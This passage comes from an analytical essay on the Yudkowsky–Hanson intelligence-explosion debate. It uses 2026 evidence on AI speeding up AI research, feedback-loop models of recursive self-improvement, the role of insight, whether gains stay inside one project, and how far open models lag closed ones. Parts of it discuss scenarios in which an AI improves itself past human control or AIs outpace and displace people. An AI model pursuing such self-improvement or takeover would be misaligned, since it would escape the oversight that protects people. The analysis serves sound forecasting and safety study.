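Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped others go faster too.

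The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that only Anthropic can run.

*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee, reports two further criticisms from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They objected to a lack of rigour and suggested that rapidly growing spending on computing power was driving Anthropic's progress. METR's finding answers the second objection for training compute. But a company also uses chips to run experiments and AI assistants, and growth in those uses could speed up research without changing the length of training runs.

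### The threshold in numbers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how strong the loop would have to be. They don't use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. Instead, they ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute.

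Their main loop has two links. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve the software. Its strength is

*k* = *r* × *e* × *c*,

where *r* is the returns parameter, *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and *c* is the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency multiplies by about 2.72. The loop sustains itself if the product is above one, which makes it a multiplication factor that allows for increasing difficulty.

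They took *r* as one, because software efficiency and research input had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They took *c* as 6.5 from Epoch's data on computing power, assuming that better software raises the ECI just as more computing power does. One ECI point then requires about 15% more efficiency. With *r* at one, software that is 15% more efficient is 15% harder to improve further. Each ECI point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort, or progress slows.

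They knew least about *e*. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If research effort had since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported their own productivity had, each point would have raised it by about 9%, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

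Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. It also applies to Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. And people are only one input to research, so making them four times as productive does not quadruple research effort.

The estimate of *r* could be too high or too low. The cited estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small training runs, or 2.5-fold for the largest, up to tenfold. The table gives *k* for four of these estimates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

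| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *k* if AI has doubled research effort | *k* if AI has quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most extreme combination is above one, but both of its figures come from published estimates. However, the calculation assumes that research input grows threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total input is now growing more than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

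At a *k* of 0.56, by the formula 1/(1 − *k*), the loop would eventually make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would with the same growth in outside inputs but no help from AI in research.

The calculation leaves out another loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower. They also describe several ways an acceleration could stall. AI may speed up only the parts of research where a computer can quickly check the result, and the other parts would then limit overall progress. Some of the quickly checked parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stall the acceleration.

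They published a list of figures that companies could release without much risk, including how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI. No public data exist on the share spent on running AI. When an earlier version of the paper came out in July, two of its authors wrote in a METR (2026) note that their calibration was "very loose", and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

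### Several times too weak, or nearly there?

The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion. He also acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

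A rough calculation from METR's later figures gives a higher value of *k*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38%. In a steady subcritical loop, the share of progress that comes from the loop equals *k*, so *k* would be about 0.4. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it would be about 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. The true value could be higher, because recent improvements haven't yet led to all the further ones they will cause, and because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

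A doubling of the pace is therefore what one would expect from a loop about halfway to the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the general point that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. His version of the multiplication factor is

*R* = *χa* / *σ*.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 20%, only 60% of that benefit reaches the next system, and the gain makes research 15% harder. Then *R* is 0.12/0.15, or 0.8. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the company's budget speeds up progress but leaves *R* unchanged.

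Like Fermi's pile, a loop that has only just crossed the threshold can look at first as if it hadn't. Delays also limit how fast the loop grows later. If *R* is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to produce better research, the effect of a gain takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the company buys.

Those who expect an explosion soon put more weight on the trend than on the present level. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, though Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Around the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. METR's *Review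 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

The trend in *e* also matters most in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity had doubled within months. If research effort also doubled, meeting the 15% threshold would require the newer model to be no more than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of the older one. But the self-reports measure people's output, not total research effort, and they are the least reliable evidence available.

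Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This doesn't contradict Naam if it means only that AI is helping to improve AI, which Naam accepts. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its successor with no human involvement. Even if this happens, the loop may not accelerate, because each improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

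On present evidence, *k* is probably below one and rising. Its rate of increase matters more than whether its current value is 0.2 or 0.5, but nobody outside the companies can say what that rate is.

### The paths Yudkowsky allowed

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed the routes to advanced AI that his theory allowed and the ones it excluded. He allowed three:

- Programmers create a mind that is less clever than they are but much faster. Its *k* rises above one, it improves itself to the level of a very smart human, and it then gains insight into intelligence and explodes.
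- Programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence create a mind that does many tasks well but can't do AI theory or handle changes to itself. They push it forward fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability.
- Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that changes itself only in ways it can prove safe.

He thought the second path less likely and said it would count against him to some degree. It also required that the mind already used enormous amounts of hardware or gained little from more, since otherwise someone could set off an explosion by giving it a hundred times as much.

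His theory excluded a self-modifying program that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. It also excluded a mind that researchers push past that level to a mildly superhuman one, while it still has no insight into its own workings and simply keeps improving smoothly. (A third exclusion, an economy of specialised AIs that takes off together, concerns locality.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough picture of which path the field has taken. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks and that Epoch finds a faster trend starting in early 2024. Since then, the best score has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

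This looks most like the path in which researchers drive progress, which Yudkowsky thought less likely. Companies train each new model with huge amounts of hardware, as he required, and a model doesn't redesign itself. By his own standard, the steady rise is some evidence against his view. The match is imperfect because AI now does much of the coding for its successors, and because "average human ability" is hard to apply to systems that beat nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others.

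The index rises 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in computing power or its equivalent in better software, so a gain of 14 points a year requires about nine times as much every year. The index has risen in a straight line while companies kept adding chips and people, and that trend doesn't show what the loop would do if they stopped.

The path that Yudkowsky excluded remains untested. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, for instance by rewriting a standard AI textbook. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Until it can, smooth progress is compatible with both Yudkowsky's theory and Hanson's.

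A clear test would come if AI took over nearly all AI research, including the choice of what to work on. On Yudkowsky's account, FOOM would then take weeks or hours. If the index instead kept rising by 14 points a year for several more years, progress would have followed the path he ruled out. If progress doubled in speed every year or so, both his timing and the prediction of a steady trend would be wrong, and Christiano's gradual takeoff would fit best.

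## Insight: knowledge that makes many problems cheap

Yudkowsky considered AI theory so important because he thought one good piece of theory could make many later improvements easy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he defined an insight as knowledge that lets whoever has it solve a range of problems with less work. His main example was Newton's calculus.

Suppose a thousand physics problems each take 50 hours to solve by ad hoc methods, for a total of 50,000 hours. If calculus takes 5,000 hours to invent and reduces each problem to 2 hours, the total falls to 7,000. But if there are only ten problems, inventing calculus and then solving them would take 5,020 hours instead of 500. The value of an insight therefore depends on how many problems it applies to as well as how much time it saves on each.

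In a cascade, one solution leads to the next. Someone who has discovered gravity may find it easier to understand a coiled spring. An insight such as calculus helps with both, and with problems nobody has thought of yet, because it isn't tied to any one problem. Insights have often led to further insights, but they don't form a cycle. Nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, then three times as powerful.

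Yudkowsky wrote a parable about creatures that evolved arithmetic. They first evolved the ability to add 5 to a number, which solved some of their problems, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases covered almost every sum they met, so general addition would no longer have helped them reproduce. Yet general addition covers all million sums of two numbers below a thousand, including sums their ancestors never needed.

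Evolution sometimes produces something like an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make far more kinds of protein than cells were using when it first evolved, so it made many later adaptations easier to evolve. But finding useful new proteins still took trial and error. Yudkowsky thought that a person with a powerful enough insight hardly has to search and can get the answer by applying it.

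### When an AI can do AI theory

Yudkowsky expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over programmers without them. He also expected an AI's growth to change abruptly once it could do AI theory, a point he called a watershed in the FOOM.

Suppose an AI can spend 80 hours following up each improvement it makes, and it takes 100 hours on average to find another. Its multiplication factor, *k*, is 0.8, so the process dies out. If the AI then discovers a principle that reduces that average to 40 hours, *k* rises to 2 with the same hardware and the same amount of time.

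*k* stays at 2 only while the AI is working on improvements that the principle covers. When those run out, each improvement again takes 100 hours and *k* falls back to 0.8, unless the AI has found another principle by then. An AI that understands theory can look for one deliberately, while a program that only tests variations, as EURISKO mostly did, can find one only by luck.

The threshold may be less sharp than this suggests. AI theory takes many skills, and a program might make small discoveries for years before it makes a large one. Hanson thought small discoveries account for most progress. If so, AI would take over research gradually, and nothing special would happen when it began making large ones.

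### Hanson's city

Hanson had blamed Engelbart's failure on a lack of small insights, and he doubted that the quality of a mind depends on a few crucial choices. He accepted that some products are "lumpy" in this way, and that the best competitor can get further ahead when a product is lumpy.

Hanson made the point with a joke about cities in a 2010 post, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. An analysis of land prices had valued the land in and around New York City at $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson attributed this mainly to how the city is organised, because people go there to deal with others they expect to find. The Earth has about 72,000 areas of the same size, and anyone who could create the same expectation in one of them could sell the land for trillions. He added that nobody really understands why New York works so well, and that much of its organisation dates from the time of horses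 and typewriters.

Hanson imagined a "city-ularity", in which some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a much better city, where every improvement attracts more people and so makes the next improvement more valuable. They spend the profits on better theories and better cities, and eventually on a war machine that conquers everyone else.

Hanson said nobody worries about a city-ularity because nobody believes a flash of insight could produce such a theory. Cities work well mostly because people have gotten many details right. Starting a new city might make changes cheaper, but only if the planners already know which changes are good. Hanson thought minds, like cities, consist of many parts that depend intricately on one another, so they improve best by gradual steps.

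The comparison makes Hanson's view clear, but it can't show that minds are like cities, which is the point in dispute. New designs are also much easier to try out in AI. A new city takes decades to build and millions of people have to move there, whereas AI developers can train a small model from scratch and discard it if it does badly. The comparison fits AI better on interdependence, since a change that helps one AI system may do little for another that already has different improvements.

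### When does the largest insight dominate?

Hanson's picture of a few large insights and many small ones can be written as a power law. Rank a field's insights from largest to smallest, and suppose that the one in position *n* contributes

1 / *n*<sup>*s*</sup>

times as much as the largest. If *s* is 1, the second insight contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A higher *s* makes the contributions fall off faster. The table gives the results for a field with a thousand insights.

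| *s* | Second insight, compared with the largest | Largest insight's share of the total | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 39% |
| 2 | 25% | 61% | 94% |

In all three cases, small insights vastly outnumber large ones. But the largest insight contributes more than the other 999 combined when *s* is 2, while missing it would hardly matter when *s* is 0.5.

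Adding more small insights doesn't always reduce the largest one's share much. With a million insights instead of a thousand, the largest still contributes 61% of the total if *s* is 2, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If *s* is 1, the sum keeps growing, and the largest insight's share falls to 7%. If *s* is 0.5, it falls to 0.05%.

Hanson could therefore be right that a mind needs thousands of small insights even if Yudkowsky is right that one large insight would make most of the difference. They need evidence of how steeply the contributions fall off from the largest insight to the smallest.

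### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined the history of 38 technological trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

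AI Impacts recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departed from it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps, which made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The researchers had picked trends they thought might contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

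Most of these jumps don't look like the result of an insight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far.

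Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are better examples, because both followed new discoveries in basic science. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. Grace left open whether jumps come from insights more often than from steady work with known methods.

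Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. Neither had a jump of more than ten years of progress. This seems to favour Hanson, but AI improves so quickly that the criterion is very hard to meet. In a technology that improves by 3% a year, a sudden gain of 34% equals ten years of progress. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every eight months, ten years of progress is a gain of about 33,000-fold. An insight could transform AI with a far smaller gain than that.

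### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and no human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

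Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had thought that a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts made by many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Its design had also become simpler, and it came from one laboratory.

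Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. They did this without improving themselves, so something that looked like FOOM did not require recursion. He said he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, where a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself. Hanson might therefore argue that even a very fast AI would take a long time to learn some facts about the real world. Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

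Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more, and he had never claimed that none were left to find. Most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He expected broad intelligence to need such combinations too, so finding the last simple tool would not let a team overtake the rest of the world. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems with broad abilities, such as the human brain, rather than a single program that plays Go.

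Hanson was right that a program for one game couldn't settle a dispute about general intelligence. Language models are a better test because their abilities are broad, and so far they partly support each side. One network, trained mostly by one general method, can write software, translate and do advanced mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that broad ability requires a complicated assembly of specialised tools. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models depend on what people have already learned, because they get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing.

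### Large and small changes in language models

Researchers can also measure how much each change to the design of language models has contributed to the efficiency of training. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible.

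They first took a small Transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, usually one at a time, then measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and some made almost none. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Hanson had described this kind of interdependence in cities, and it means that many small improvements can produce a smaller total gain than their separate effects suggest.

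They then compared the designs at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, grew with computing power. In their experiments, the advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance that both had to reach. They estimated that it was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and larger for those of 2023.

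The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. The earlier rule, Kaplan scaling, used too little text. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it, increases model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. The table shows how much each change contributed at the scale of 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is based on the logarithm of the gain, so two tenfold gains would count equally.

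| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second change contributed a little under a quarter as much as the first, so these figures resemble the power law with *s* = 2. If the figures are right, a few large changes dominated this part of AI.

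The figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, because the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The trend they fitted starts at about 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a million times fewer than the training runs of 2023. A small error in how the LSTM improves with scale would greatly change the 352-fold figure, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results.

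Their total is also only 3,360-fold, and the estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large. If small improvements account for the whole gap, the Transformer's share falls from 72% to 59%, and the two large changes together still make up 72%. But the missing gain may come partly from better training data, which they didn't test. They cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han, who write in its title that progress in pretraining, the main stage of training, "is mostly coming from data". Better data could come from one powerful method or from thousands of small decisions about what to include. If it came mostly from small decisions, the history of language models would look much more like Hanson's city.

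What counts as one insight also matters. The Transformer combined several existing ideas, including one from computer vision. Counting the Transformer as a single insight makes progress look more concentrated than counting each idea separately.

The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to these models improved performance about as much as using ten times more computing power in pretraining. A gain of that size from one change would be further evidence that progress is uneven.

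### A jump or a faster pace?

If two changes account for most of the progress, AI's record may look smooth because the Transformer's benefits arrived gradually, as developers increased the computing power used to train notable models about fourfold a year. In that case, part of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was one idea from 2017 becoming more valuable as training runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same further improvement, mixture of experts, with each trained on more computing power than the last. The series involves no new discoveries, yet its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the models stay twice as efficient throughout.

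This makes a sudden explosion from a single insight less likely. An AI that discovered the next Transformer might gain little until it had enough computing power to use it. It might not even notice the discovery, because an idea that works very well at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. An AI that already had a large amount of computing power would be an exception.

The pace of progress after an insight depends on whether the insight improves the software itself or makes further improvements easier to find. Suppose a laboratory makes its software 10% more efficient each year. An insight that doubles the software's efficiency provides about seven years of progress at once, but the laboratory then goes back to 10% a year. An insight that halves the work needed to find improvements raises the pace to about 20% a year, and the laboratory stays at that pace as long as improvements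 don't get harder to find.

Progress has sometimes sped up and stayed faster. After the printing press, the time it took for European book production to double fell from 104 years to 43. In 1987, a newly discovered material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. But a faster steady pace is not an intelligence explosion. For that, insight would have to work together with recursion, with each insight reducing the work needed for the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining ones adds to it.

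The evidence from language models gives some support to Yudkowsky's threshold. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an AI that could make every small improvement but neither of the two large ones would have produced only about 12% of the measured progress up to 2023. So an AI could handle much of the routine work of research and still miss most of what drives progress. METR's reported conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training is consistent with this. If AI learns to make those contributions, its effect on the pace of research could grow much faster than its share of the work.

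## Whether gains can stay inside one project

An insight that halves the work of AI research gives a laboratory a lasting lead only if its rivals don't soon have the same insight. An intelligence explosion could happen either way.

Suppose ten equal companies share everything they find, and each improvement leads on average to 1.5 more, spread evenly among them. The field has a multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.5, so its progress explodes. But the company that made the first improvement makes, on average, only 0.15 of the further ones, so no company could sustain the explosion alone, and all ten improve at the same rate. An argument for FOOM therefore needs locality, the claim that gains stay inside one project, as a separate premise.

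### What makes competitors unequal

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in 2008, Hanson treated locality as a question about any race between firms, such as lawnmower makers working on their next model. He asked what determines how far the best firm gets ahead of the others. These are some of the factors on his list that widen the gap:

- Firms have unequal resources, or each win makes the next one easier.
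- A firm can seize something valuable cheaply and then defend it.
- Quality depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones.

And these narrow it:

- Firms buy inputs from one another, so a winner's suppliers gain too.
- Information leaks out, and rivals copy the best design.
- Firms use the same standards, which makes leaked information easier to understand and apply.
- Firms own large shares in one another and so have less reason to keep secrets.

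Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested additions, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought the second explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this second factor, and he saw no reason why AIs should build on their own wins more than human teams with good tools do.

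Hanson expected AI projects to share a great deal. He argued that almost every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of styles (some early cars ran on steam) and then settles on a few. In his view, academic researchers could build incompatible AIs because they wanted to publish papers, but commercial developers would try much harder to match standards. People who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that pooled their improvements.

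Hanson also distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add separately. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share most of it, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead of everyone else, a project would need a long run of architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that was not nearly enough.

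He had called this a common bias among futurists in a 1999 essay, which he reprinted during the debate. They imagine that future groups will be as self-sufficient as a small tribe, although advances in each part of the real economy depend on advances everywhere else.

### Minds that cannot exchange parts

On 3 December, Yudkowsky described the future he took Hanson to expect, while warning that he might have it wrong. Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy explodes together. He thought his theory excluded this, for the following reasons:

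1. Human-level work in one field takes most of a mind. An AI that could do biology research could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make other things.
2. AIs can't easily trade what they have learned. If two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept. They would need a special language to exchange those thoughts, and AIs with different architectures would find it much harder still.
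3. Changes to code face the same barrier. An AI can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to an AI with different code.
4. General insights, such as a new algorithm, travel better. But an AI that understood one well enough to install it could already do AI theory, and by then Yudkowsky expected the explosion to have begun.
5. Improvements therefore stay where they are made, and so do the further improvements that they lead to.

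He pointed to the AI of 2008 as evidence. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but couldn't buy ready-made learned content and plug it in. Cheap computing power would make it even easier to share the data and let each program learn for itself.

The fourth step leaves out human researchers, who can read about an algorithm and implement it in their own system long before any AI can do so. As long as people do much of the research, insights can spread between projects whose AIs have nothing in common.

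Yudkowsky also argued that sharing improvements among AIs wouldn't protect humanity. Nobody could install them in a human brain, so AIs might stay level with one another while people fell behind, like a country that can't adopt new technology. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would struggle to get rid of people without threatening those institutions.

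### How much must a project do for itself?

Yudkowsky's best argument against locality was his own point about Engelbart, that a 50% gain does little for a team that makes only 1% of the progress it uses. In general, if a project makes a share *s* of its progress and becomes more productive by a proportion *g*, its overall progress is

1 + *sg*

times as fast as before. A small share also weakens the project's own feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. If the whole field has a multiplication factor of *k*, and improvements are spread in proportion to each project's share, the project's own factor is *sk*.

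The table assumes that rivals get none of the project's gain and that the project still receives everyone else's improvements. The lead is the time rivals would need, at their own pace, to reach the project's level.

| Project's share of the progress it uses | Overall speed-up from a 50% gain | Lead after a year | *k* the field needs for the project's own loop to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2 days | 100 |
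| 10% | 5% | 18 days | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 5 weeks | 5 |
| 50% | 25% | 3 months | 2 |
| 80% | 40% | 5 months | 1.25 |

A project whose researchers became 50% more productive would have to produce two thirds of its progress itself to get four months ahead within a year. If they became four times as productive, it would need to produce only 11% itself.

A project's share of the world's research can also grow. Suppose a project does one unit of research while the rest of the world does 99. If AI multiplies the project's research by a hundred and nobody else has that AI, the project does slightly more than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky therefore thought Engelbart's case would have been different if his tools had automated more and more of the thinking that other people did.

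He illustrated the general point with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Today, a laboratory's report of a 50% better battery changes very little, because somebody has to build a factory first. If machines could rebuild every device at once, the same report might set off a military crisis. The more of its own supply chain a project takes over, the more each gain improves the project itself, and the less stable a race becomes, even when everyone starts out equal.

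But he also explained how such a race could stay close. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 90%, so no country need suddenly acquire machines that copy themselves. By the time one country reached 100%, the others would be close. AI research may go the same way if companies automate it gradually.

### What AI companies came to share

Events have favoured Hanson on shared designs. Most leading language models use some version of the Transformer. Google's researchers published that design and the Chinchilla scaling rule, which together account for about 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A company outside Google could therefore have made at most about 12% of that progress itself. A private gain that sped up this share by 50% would have sped up the company's overall progress by only 6%.

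Developers also share learned content by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models are close to the ready-made content that Yudkowsky said nobody could buy in 2008. A company can train one further for its own purposes without repeating the original training.

Developers can copy some of what a strong closed model has learned by using a method called distillation. They send the model many questions, collect its answers and train another model to give similar ones. Although the two models may represent an apple differently inside, both can write about it in English, so distillation gets around the barrier in Yudkowsky's second step. But it copies the strong model's behavior and not the method used to train it, so a rival that relies on distillation still can't produce the next model alone.

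Yudkowsky was right about other things. One language model does many different jobs, as his toaster comparison implied, and developers can't simply move parameters between two models with different designs. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but language models have come much closer to this than he expected. He did add that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, which language models do by training on human writing.

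Companies still keep a lot private. Anthropic, for example, cut evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### How far behind are the open models?

The time open models take to catch up gives a rough measure of how fast gains spread. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, though it didn't fully catch up.

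In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. To measure the lag, it took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag, because the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

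The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open models' lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

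The closed models in that comparison came out before April 2026, when two others, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps. In July, Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. The Decoder reports that it still beat GLM-5.2, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap with the leading models. If so, copying another model's outputs works less well for the hardest skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in hacking ability.

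All these lags depend on the level at which the models are compared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, by Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The true lag could also be longer than public tests show. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones.

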